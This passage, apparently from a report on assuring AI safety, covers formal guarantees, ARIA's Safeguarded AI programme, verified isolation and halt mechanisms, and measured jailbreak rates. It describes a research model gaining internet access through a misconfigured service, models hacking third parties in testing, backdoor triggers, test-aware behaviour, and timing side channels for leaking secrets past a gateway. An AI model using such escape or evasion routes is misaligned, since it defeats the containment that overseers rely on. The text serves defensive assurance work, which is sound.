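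An Airbus A340 had a similar problem in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier was in charge. It calculated the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms.

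The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended that the monitor always be able to trigger the low-fuel warning. Littlewood and Rushby concluded that guards should check properties taken from the safety case, such as how much fuel is in each tank, rather than whether each component meets its own requirements.

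## Extending proof to what an AI system does in the world

A geofence or a spending limit works because one simple rule covers the danger. Many harms depend instead on what an action causes later. Whether a command to a power station leads to a blackout, for example, depends on the rest of the grid, so proving the command safe requires a mathematical description of the grid. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed building AI systems around proofs of this kind. Their design has three parts:

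- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects
- a **verifier**, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system itself can stay opaque, as it can behind one of Bloomfield and Rushby's guards.

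### A battery on an island grid

Suppose a small neural network controls a large battery on an island's power grid. The grid's frequency is normally 50 hertz (Hz). It falls when customers use more power than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. Once a second, the network sets how much power the battery adds or absorbs.

The world model needs only one equation. Let x be the difference between the actual frequency and 50 Hz. One second later, the difference will be

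x + u + w,

where u is the change caused by the battery and w is the change caused by everything else, such as a gust at the wind farm. The engineers don't try to predict w. They assume only that it never exceeds 0.1 Hz in either direction. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in the same way: the model allows a range of possibilities, and the verifier has to check them all.

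The safety specification is that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz.

For the verifier, the engineers use a tool like those that analysed ACAS Xu. It proves that whenever x is between −0.3 and 0.3, the network chooses a u that puts x + u between −0.2 and 0.2. Adding w moves the result by at most 0.1, so x is still between −0.3 and 0.3 a second later. This is an invariant, like the daily spending limit, so the frequency always stays between 49.7 and 50.3 Hz.

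The proof is valid, but the model omits the battery's charge. On a long windless evening the battery would run flat, and u would be zero whatever the network decided. If a full battery lasts an hour at full power, the engineers could certify the system for 15 minutes at a time, and only when the battery is between a quarter and three-quarters full. The battery then couldn't run flat or fill up before the certificate expired. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such time limits because a short period is easier to verify. If the engineers can't renew the certificate, the system switches to a safe mode.

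The finished certificate might read:

> For the next 15 minutes, the frequency will stay between 49.7 and 50.3 Hz, provided that:
> - it starts in that range, and nothing except the battery changes it by more than 0.1 Hz in a second
> - the battery starts between 25% and 75% full and delivers the power requested
> - the frequency meter is accurate
> - the network in use is the one analysed, and the verification tool worked correctly.

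It doesn't cover overloaded cables or unsafe voltages, because neither the model nor the specification mentions them.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of a system on its own scale. The battery would score roughly as follows.

| Part | Lowest level | The battery | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: a model that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the proof covers every possible world |
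| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Researchers already combine language models with grid simulators, but with weaker guarantees than the battery's certificate. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends leaving all calculations to trusted tools such as power-flow solvers, which work out the voltages and flows across a grid. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), one AI agent tries a plan on a simulated grid, and another checks whether the plan solved the problem without creating a new one. If the plan made things worse, the system undoes it. These checks cover only the simulated situation, while the certificate covers every disturbance up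 to 0.1 Hz.

### How often the model may be wrong

Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in any second. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula by which the system then has at least a (1 − ε)^n chance of meeting its specification for n seconds. To keep the chance of failure in an hour down to 10^-7, ε must be no more than about 2.8 × 10^-11, or one wrong second in 1,100 years. As with any rate of 10^-7 per hour, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3,400 years of grid records without a violation. The proof establishes how the network behaves, but validating the world model still requires an impractical amount of testing.

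A monitor and a backup controller can greatly reduce the evidence needed. If x passes 0.3, one of the certificate's assumptions must be false, and the monitor can hand control to a conventional backup before x reaches 0.5. Suppose the model fails at most once in 1,000 hours, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the backup has any flaw. Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication then gives a combined failure rate of at most 10^-3 × 10^-4 = 10^-7 per hour. Four months of records would be enough to support the figure for the model. But the backup counts as flawed if any disturbance that actually occurs is too big for it. For example, the sudden loss of the island's largest generator might push the frequency past both limits before the backup could respond.

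### The case for guarantees

Proponents of proof argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A model could also contain a planted trigger that testers have no practical way of finding, or it might behave well only because it recognises the test. A proof about the system's outputs would still hold in these cases, because it doesn't depend on why the system chose them.

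Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. That is about 5 × 10^-8 per hour, which meets the threshold for extreme reliability. Bridge engineers work with approximate models and generous safety margins, so the example supports the idea that a useful model needn't be exact. But the engineers also had many decades of collapses to learn from.

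A certificate could also help parties who don't trust each other, because a regulator or a rival country could check the proof and dispute the assumptions without relying on the developer's word. Once researchers have built good specifications and verification tools, applying them to the next AI system should take much less work.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the stronger claim in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They reason that a sufficiently capable AI system will find any weakness its designers leave, so partial protection will eventually fail. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the plan, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory chips and processors, and prove from physics that each one meets its specification and reveals tampering. They would then combine these parts into larger systems, whose proofs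 would build on those of the parts. Early products could include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. AI would handle the difficult task of finding the proofs, and a checker of a few hundred lines of code could confirm them.

### What ARIA funds now

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting some of these ideas into practice in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple first directed and Nora Ammann now leads. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only with a proof of safety. ARIA (2024) offered ten teams a total of £5.4 million in a first round of funding for applications and planned a second round of £8.4 million.

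ARIA has since cancelled an £18 million award for specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. In the second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

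| | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Show that AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers | Make society more resilient by greatly extending the speed, scale and scope of formal verification |
| The £18 million | Specialised machine learning | Open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models and proofs |
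| First applications | Energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | Cybersecurity, with physical systems to follow |

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded projects on the theory behind the tools and marks seven of them as closed. Some of the programme's research would help with larger versions of the battery problem. Ammann writes that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a whole power grid stable. An alternative is to train a second network as a certificate, which assigns every state of the grid a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If a checker can prove that the number never rises, and that every dangerous state has a higher number than any starting state, the grid can never reach a dangerous state. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check.

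In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for cybersecurity projects. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), it sought three to six teams to build software with machine-checked proofs and one independent team to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks and the attackers have one, and the remaining week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA wants the attackers to expose any gaps in the specifications, threat models and trusted bases. Its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, still lists the winning teams as to be announced.

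Starting with cybersecurity makes the world model much simpler, because it only has to describe code and the data that reaches it. The guarantee is narrower as a result. ARIA excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, and cites an estimate that purely digital attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

### Can anyone model people or biology well enough?

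Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the code would run as designed, not that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions.

Dickson thinks adequate models of the most serious AI threats are far out of reach. Predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Scientists also lack the measurements needed to start a whole-body simulation. A misleading answer from a chatbot may be even harder to model, because its effects depend on who reads it and what they do next.

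Ammann replied that a model has to be sound, meaning that everything in it is true, but it doesn't have to be complete. The battery's model, for example, supports a theorem without predicting the wind. A DNA synthesiser may not need a model of the body either. Omohundro would have it make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Proving that the machine makes only listed sequences mostly means proving that it compares text correctly, which current methods can do. The proof wouldn't show that the board had judged each sequence correctly, or that nobody could join approved fragments into something dangerous.

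For sequences that nobody has approved, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell. This check would block some useful gene therapies as well as dangerous viruses. It requires much less than simulating a body, but it still depends on a reliable model of how proteins interact. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

Ammann's reply is convincing for systems with tight physical limits, but safety is harder to guarantee when the model has to allow a wider range of possibilities. If the island's engineers allowed w to reach 0.3 Hz instead of 0.1, they would need a battery three times as powerful. For human behaviour, the range may be so wide that the verifier would reject every useful action.

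Dickson also doubts that AI will improve the models in time to help. Software proofs have become far cheaper to produce since then, but cheaper proofs don't make the models more accurate. The AI agents that verified xv6 also found a bug in a standard processor model, which is some encouraging evidence that AI can help with accuracy. However, a processor model can be checked against the processor's written design, and no such design exists for the human body.

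Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine they have is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication backed by tamper-resistant hardware, which the buyer would then have to trust.

### Does the proof only move the difficulty?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that the three-part design has only moved the problem "around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool used by about a million developers, likes formal verification but would rather people spent the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

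Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because the island's engineers can argue about the 0.1 Hz limit, compare it with records and set an alarm for when it fails. They couldn't do any of this with an assumption hidden in training data. But Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty remains, as the 3,400 years of grid records show.

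Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to endanger humanity would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow so easily, because a verifier needs a model that covers everything the system might do, and an attacker's model only has to be good enough for one plan to succeed. The attacker's model may also be impossible for humans to audit.

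Hatfield-Dodds also objects that language models are far too large for verification tools, and Ammann largely agrees. The proposal avoids the problem by checking a large model's outputs instead of its parameters, or by using a small network like the battery's.

Some proponents would restrict powerful AI to answering formal questions, so that it serves as a tool and not an agent. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable, because anyone could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers. Omohundro responds that provably secure infrastructure would limit the damage such agents could do. That depends on securing enough infrastructure before such agents exist.

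### What undecidability rules out

Some critics cite theorems showing that no computer can decide, for every program, whether it is safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows what these theorems do and don't rule out. In the paper's example, a gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI assistant and has to approve the ones that will never perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe.

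A program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but Pérez-Acle describes the conjecture as still unproved. To certify the program, a gatekeeper would need a proof of the conjecture.

The general proof uses the same trick. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it and opens the safe if it finishes. This program is safe only if the computation never finishes, so a gatekeeper that could eventually certify every safe program and no unsafe one could also identify every computation that never finishes. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no procedure can do this. Anyone who watches an unsafe program for long enough, however, will see it open the safe.

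More rules wouldn't close the gap. A program could be written to open the safe if the gatekeeper certifies it and otherwise do nothing. A gatekeeper that never makes a mistake can't certify this program, because the program would then open the safe. The program therefore does nothing and is safe. Pérez-Acle proves that every reliable rulebook fails to certify some safe program of about the rulebook's own length.

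A time limit makes the question answerable, but any checker that is always right must run for almost the whole limit on some programs. Finite memory doesn't help much either, since a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states.

Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe by writing it with the proof in mind and rejecting any version they can't prove safe. The battery's network does the same fixed amount of arithmetic every second, so each computation always finishes, and the invariant covers any number of seconds. The Linux kernel already screens BPF programs this way, admitting those it can prove safe and rejecting the rest, including some that are harmless.

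Difficult programs also seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, test runs of eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, while runs of 128 steps missed none. An AI system trying to get past the gatekeeper wouldn't choose programs at random, so the gatekeeper should require a proof rather than rely on a test run. Undecidability therefore limits how many useful programs a gatekeeper can approve, but it doesn't make the approvals less reliable.

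### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree most about the accuracy of world models, which can be measured one system at a time. A grid operator could publish the model's limits in advance and count how often real conditions violate them. To support a rate of 10^-7 violations per hour, 100 similar grids would have to run for 34 years without one. Physical limits could provide stronger evidence. For instance, if no generator on the island is large enough to move the frequency by 0.1 Hz in a second, no single breakdown can violate the model. In biology, modellers could commit to a rule for rejecting DNA sequences, and independent scientists could count the known pathogens it passes and the useful sequences it blocks.

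They also disagree about whether anyone can write good enough specifications. If the island's controller could disconnect customers as well as run the battery, it could meet a specification for steady frequency by blacking out a town. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to decide through collective deliberation which risks are acceptable, and ARIA funds research on how to do that. ARIA's cybersecurity attacks could show how often specifications are the weak point, if the attackers record whether each success came from a faulty proof, a false assumption or a harmful action that the specification allowed. Having separate groups write specifications for the same system would also help, by showing which harms each group missed.

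The remaining disagreement is about how much of AI's work the method could cover. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. Ammann sees power grids and supply chains as good candidates but doesn't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because language is too open-ended. Critics object that supporters cite the dangers of general AI to show why guarantees matter, but use narrow systems to show that guarantees are feasible. A fair test would give a general AI agent a representative set of jobs, with and without a gatekeeper, and compare how many it completed and at what cost. If the agent could complete only jobs like grid control and software verification with the gatekeeper, the method could still protect critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks, but it couldn't guarantee the safety of most of what general AI systems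 do.

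## Assuring the computing infrastructure around a model

Much of an AI safety case concerns ordinary computing equipment. The case may claim that a model cannot escape its machine, that nobody can copy its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or that operators can stop it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because the complexity of AI models makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. That obstacle is smaller for the computers around the model, which follow written designs and often have short specifications.

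These computers may have to withstand an attack by the model running on them. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third parties during testing. A proof gives more assurance against such an attack than a failure rate measured on ordinary work.

### What engineers can prove about each part

| Part | A provable property | What stays assumed |
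|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the machine | A program in one compartment cannot read or change another's memory | The processor enforces memory permissions, and no other device bypasses them |
| Network gateway | Every message it forwards matches a written rule | The rules are strict enough, and no other route exists |
| Access to weights | No request succeeds unless the policy allows it | The policy is right, and nobody with permission abuses it |
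| Signed software | The machine starts only programs with a valid signature | The signing key is secret, and the signed program is the one people reviewed |
| Compilers and chip code | The chip does what the source program says | The chip's physical behaviour matches its design |
| Halt mechanism | No model output appears more than a set time after a halt order | Every machine that can run the model has the mechanism |

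Some of the most advanced proofs are about isolation. Cloud companies divide one computer into several virtual machines, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. Parno (2026) reports in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* that Amazon has proved key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine correct, using a tool that automatically checks Rust code against a specification. seL4 also has isolation proofs, and Alcides Fonseca notes in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Anthropic and Theorem have proved isolation for a sandbox built on xv6, a teaching operating system. A large model also needs accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of its arithmetic. These can often write directly to the computer's memory, so an isolation proof must either cover the unit that restricts this access or assume that the unit is configured correctly.

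For access to weights, Amazon's access-control language, Cedar, shows a common gap between the program that was proved correct and the one in use. Its developers verified a reference version in Lean, but the production version is in Rust, and they rely on testing to check that the two agree. Fonseca quotes their reasons for not running the Lean version: few programmers know the language, it lacks useful libraries, and debugging could mean tracing generated C code back to Lean.

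Weights are at least a well-defined thing to protect. RAND, an American research institute, notes that a company can keep them in one place, whereas its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people. A safety case can therefore support a strong claim that nobody will copy the weights, but only a much weaker claim that nobody will learn how to build a similar model.

Signatures depend on cryptographic code, which engineers can already verify without making it too slow. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* cites HACL*, a library of such code, as proof. But a valid signature shows only that somebody with the key approved the program. If an attacker changes the program before the company signs it, the signature will be valid and every machine will accept the altered version.

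Combining these proofs is harder than collecting them. Galois describes a "Formal Babel" in which researchers have written dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of C and of how memory behaves. If a hypervisor's proof uses one description and the compiler's proof uses another, someone has to show that the two descriptions agree. Otherwise, anyone who combines the proofs is assuming that they do.

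### Choosing what to prove first

In June 2026 RAND published a study of whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure" on which AI runs, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), an online discussion page. RAND surveyed experts and used ratings of importance and tractability.

A project can have one of those qualities without the other. The code that checks a signature is short and rarely changes, so verifying it is tractable. The software that controls an accelerator may matter just as much for isolation, but it is far larger and changes with each generation of chips. A company that chose only the tractable projects could finish many proofs and still leave the easiest escape route open.

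Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, predicted in June 2026 that verified compilers, a memory-safe Linux and a verified chip would exist by the end of 2027. He gave each a probability of more than 80%. That implies a probability of more than 40% that all three will arrive on time, or more than 51% if they are independent. The true probability is probably higher than it would be under independence, because all three depend on how quickly AI improves at writing proofs.

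Irving also cautioned about specifications written by AI. If one system writes both the specification and the code and has misunderstood the task, both may contain the same mistake, and the proof will still show that the code meets the specification. The problem is older than AI-written proofs, as the title of Galois' 2025 essay *Specifications Don't Exist* suggests.

The caveat matters less for a memory-safe Linux than for a verified chip. Memory safety means roughly the same thing for every program, so people can write its definition once and study it carefully. Verifying a chip requires a description of every instruction, and an AI accelerator may have no public description to start from.

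### Progress since June

Verification has advanced furthest for compilers. CompCert already covered a subset of C, and Fonseca reports that the company AutoResearch has verified seven tools for WebAssembly, a format often used to run untrusted programs. The verification reportedly extends down to the finished executable file and its requests to the operating system. Even an ordinary compiler can introduce a serious security flaw. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, a compilation error in an earlier Linux kernel could have let attackers gain extra privileges.

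Linux would be a much bigger job than xv6, whose proof needed about 240 lines for each line of code. At that ratio, Linux's 30 million lines would need about 7 billion lines of proof, 40 times as many as Anthropic and Theorem produced for their 123 libraries. The real figure could be far lower, because memory safety is a narrower property than those proved for xv6 and a data centre could leave out most of the drivers. Developers could also rewrite the riskiest parts in Rust. Researchers have proved that Rust's rules guarantee memory safety, but not that its compiler implements them correctly.

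The clearest progress on chips comes from one person. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing a small group of AI agents for five weeks, using consumer subscriptions. The agents produced application code, a verified compiler and a small RISC-V processor, which Hickey sent for manufacture. No person wrote the processor's design code or reviewed a proof.

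Only part of the chip came from proved designs. The first version submitted had 902 flip-flops, the one-bit memory cells that hold a processor's state. Lean had checked the designs behind 288 of them, or 31.9%, and agents wrote the rest in an ordinary hardware language. The 288 were in the units that multiply and add numbers and the circuits that move data in and out of those units. This kind of arithmetic takes up most of a neural network's running time, but the processor core, which would have to enforce memory permissions, was in the unproved part of the chip.

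The links between the specification and the silicon also vary in strength. Lean checks the step from the specification to the generated design. Separate tools then check that later versions, down to the final list of circuits, are equivalent to that design. Three agents built the three checkers, which disagreed twice before the agents reconciled them. The proof does not cover semiconductor physics. Hickey calls the design modest, whereas an AI accelerator has tens of billions of transistors.

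Hickey's method partly answers Irving's caveat. A person writes the requirements in ordinary language before the agents write any code, and other agents check the requirements for gaps. The agents must also prove that a short, readable statement follows from the full specification. A reader who needs only the short statement doesn't have to trust the full specification. This doesn't help if the person forgot to ask for something.

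Verification of the software that runs on accelerators is at an earlier stage. The start-up SF-Tensor is using Lean to write a formal description of PTX, an intermediate language that programs for NVIDIA's chips are compiled into before being translated to machine code. Proofs based on this description would still depend on that final translation and the chip itself being correct.

Even defining a correct result takes care, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of additions. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 equals 1, but 10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) equals 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding. Accelerators split long sums between thousands of circuits, so an accelerator's specification has to fix the order of additions or allow a range of answers.

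### Hardware faults

A proof about a chip's design doesn't stop the chip from breaking. Engineers often measure hardware reliability in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours, and the threshold for extreme reliability is 100 FIT. A single part can meet that threshold, but if each of 100,000 machines has dangerous faults at that rate, the data centre will have one about every four days.

Stray particles can flip a bit in memory, including a bit that records which program may use which memory. Suppose the permission tables fill a million words of memory, and each word suffers one flip per billion hours. Without protection, the tables would suffer a flip every 1,000 hours. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits, which let it repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two. If it repairs every word once an hour, it will meet a word with two flips at a rate of about

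10^6 × (10^-9)² / 2 = 5 × 10^-13 per hour.

The machine can then stop safely. This calculation assumes that bits flip independently, but one broken memory chip can damage many bits of a word at once.

A processor can also compute a wrong result without reporting an error. A mistake in the model's own arithmetic may change only a word of a reply, but one in the code that controls access to the weights could let in someone who should have been refused. Designers can run that small piece of code on two processors and refuse access if the results differ, much as one flight computer checks another.

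Attackers can cause some faults deliberately. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in the rows next to them. A manufacturer's figure for random flips can't be used to estimate how soon such a program could cause one.

### Working through one claim

The next table breaks down the claim that "nothing in this machine reaches the internet except through the gateway". The machine is a server running a model, and the gateway is a separate computer that forwards only permitted messages. The figures for hardware and insiders are illustrative.

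| Part of the claim | Support | Failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The hypervisor gives the model only one network channel, to the gateway | Proved | 0, if the trusted base is right |
| Random hardware faults don't open another channel | Measured by the manufacturer | 10^-8 |
| No setting or cable provides another route | Measured by a year of scans on 1,000 machines, with no faults found | At most 3.4 × 10^-7 or 3.4 × 10^-4 |
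| No insider adds a route | Assumed | 10^-6 |
| No information leaks through a side channel | Assumed | No figure |

The third row is about misconfiguration. Many servers contain a management controller, a small computer that lets staff repair the server remotely through a separate network port. If someone connects that port to an office network, the server has a second route to the internet. The proof about the hypervisor is still valid, because the hypervisor doesn't control that port.

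The row has two figures because the machines may not fail independently. A thousand machines running for a year provide 8.8 million machine-hours, for which the 3/t rule gives a bound of 3.4 × 10^-7 per hour. But if all the machines copy their settings from one template, a mistake in it affects them all. They then provide little more evidence than one machine running for a year, which supports a bound of only 3.4 × 10^-4 per hour.

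If the machines share a template, the bounds and rates in the table add up to about 3.4 × 10^-4 per hour, and misconfiguration accounts for more than 99% of that total. The overall claim therefore has only the weak level of assurance, despite the proof. A better hypervisor or more reliable memory would barely change the total. If the machines' settings were independent, the total would fall to about 1.4 × 10^-6 per hour, and the risk from insiders would determine the level of assurance.

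The insider figure corresponds to about a 1% chance per year that an administrator misuses a password or loses it to a thief. Requiring two administrators to approve every change would reduce the figure to 10^-8 per hour if their failures were independent. They may not be, since the same fraudulent email could fool both administrators.

The most effective improvement is to remove routes physically, so that no setting can open them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that do this to protect models against the most capable governments. They would divide the system into strictly separate zones that communicate through formally verified protocols. Data diodes would let signals travel in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other, so no software can reverse it.

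These facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. RAND says they could be built now with proven technology, but it recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next steps, so there is no operating record to measure.

The gateway also needs a strict specification. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access through a misconfigured service for looking up network addresses, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If a gateway permits a service that forwards messages, the claim can be true even while the model communicates with the outside world. A stronger claim would cover every system the machine can contact, directly or indirectly.

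Even permitted messages can leak information through side channels such as timing. If the model may send one message a second, it can send each one slightly early or late to transmit one hidden bit a second. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit password would take a little over four minutes, while leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years. Weights are easier to protect than small secrets because they are so large, and a gateway can use this by limiting the total data that leaves. At one gigabyte a day, copying a terabyte would take 1,000 days. Engineers could prove that the gateway enforces this limit, because it is a simple invariant like the agent's daily spending limit.

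OpenAI relies on testing to check the isolation around its models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company places research models inside a restricted sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. This is a more demanding test than random inputs, but it doesn't prove that the isolation will hold. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers. Two layers can still share a weakness if the same people write both sets of rules from the same list of permitted services.

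### Halting a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains and monitors its models. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay arises because servers store their permission to run for a short time before checking again. If Control Room fails, output from frontier research models also stops.

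The 35 seconds is an operating figure, not a theorem, but the design would suit a proof. Suppose that a server may rely on a stored permission for at most c seconds, that a halt order takes at most d seconds to reach the permission system, and that clock errors add at most e seconds. Once the order arrives, the system issues no new permissions. The last permission therefore expires, and all output stops, within

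c + d + e seconds.

With invented values of c = 30, d = 3 and e = 2, the limit would be 35 seconds. The same argument covers a failure of Control Room, since a broken system issues no permissions either. Reducing c would make halting faster, but the servers would have to check more often, and a brief fault in the permission system would interrupt more work.

Testing could support a weaker claim. By the 3/n rule, about four months of successful hourly drills could support a failure probability of 10^-3 per order, but 10^-7 would take 3,400 years. Drills are also unlikely to include rare combinations of events, such as a network fault at the moment of the order. A proof would cover these combinations if its model included them.

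Both the proof and the drills would assume that every server able to run the model makes the check, and that nobody has copied the weights to a server that doesn't. Stopping the model's output also doesn't undo what it has already done or end programs it has started elsewhere. OpenAI describes an example of 10,000 agents working on one mathematics problem. If each took one action a second, they would take 350,000 actions in 35 seconds.

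A person or an automated system also has to give the order to stop a job. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitor detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. A month earlier, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described a rule that a flagged process must halt if staff cannot dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. Either the rule did not yet apply to that job or it did not work as intended.

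OpenAI now stops a job automatically when the monitor detects internet access. With the same detection time and a 35-second halt, the September job would have stopped within about 16 minutes, nearly all of which would have been spent detecting the problem.

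## Assuring what the model itself does

The proofs and permissions around a model limit what it can reach, but not what it does within those limits. A safety case may therefore also claim that the model or its filters will block dangerous requests, that the model will not deceive or cheat, or that it lacks a dangerous capability. Nobody can write a complete specification of dangerous requests or honest work, so the evidence for these claims comes mostly from running tests and counting failures.

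By the 3/n rule, 10,000 trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. This bound applies only to that mix of trials. Supporting a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million representative trials without a failure. Published tests of leading models need far fewer trials, because most of the models fail often enough for a few hundred trials to reveal failures.

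### Refusing dangerous requests

The start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It includes recent independent results for misuse safeguards. The tests use single messages and longer conversations designed to get help with chemical or biological weapons, and measure the chance that one attempt succeeds. The last column below assumes that attempts succeed independently.

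| Model | Chemical | Biological | Attempts for an even chance of success, chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for chemical requests would have to fall 14,000-fold to reach one in a million. In a public contest Gray Swan held in November 2026, attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

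These averages combine attackers with very different success rates. Gray Swan counted 157,308 successes in 5.7 million contest attempts by 4,508 people, or 2.8%. If every attempt independently had that chance, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The contestants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, but about three-quarters of them never succeeded. Some probably gave up early, and others were less skilled.

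Because people can reuse and share a prompt that works, a safety case needs a claim about how much effort a skilled attacker would need to find the first one. Limiting attempts can help, provided the attacker can't simply open more accounts. If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker whose account closes after three tries has a 4% chance of succeeding, compared with near certainty after 500 tries.

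A model can also give a harmful answer without any clever attack, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five small open models on 313 openly harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it answered each question 10,000 times with words chosen partly at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

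A separate model judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would flag 63% of the questions. False alarms probably don't explain most of the result, because the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the questions when Olmo-3-7B answered them. A test that asked each question once would have missed most of these failures.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

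Testers can learn more from a prompt by estimating how likely it is to produce a harmful answer than by checking a single answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p, and use it to predict failures that the test was too small to show. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000.
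2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a random sample behave. On this line, making the prompt ten times rarer always multiplies −log p by the same fraction, which is two-thirds in the invented example below.

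| Rarity of the prompt | Chance that it produces a harmful answer | Source |
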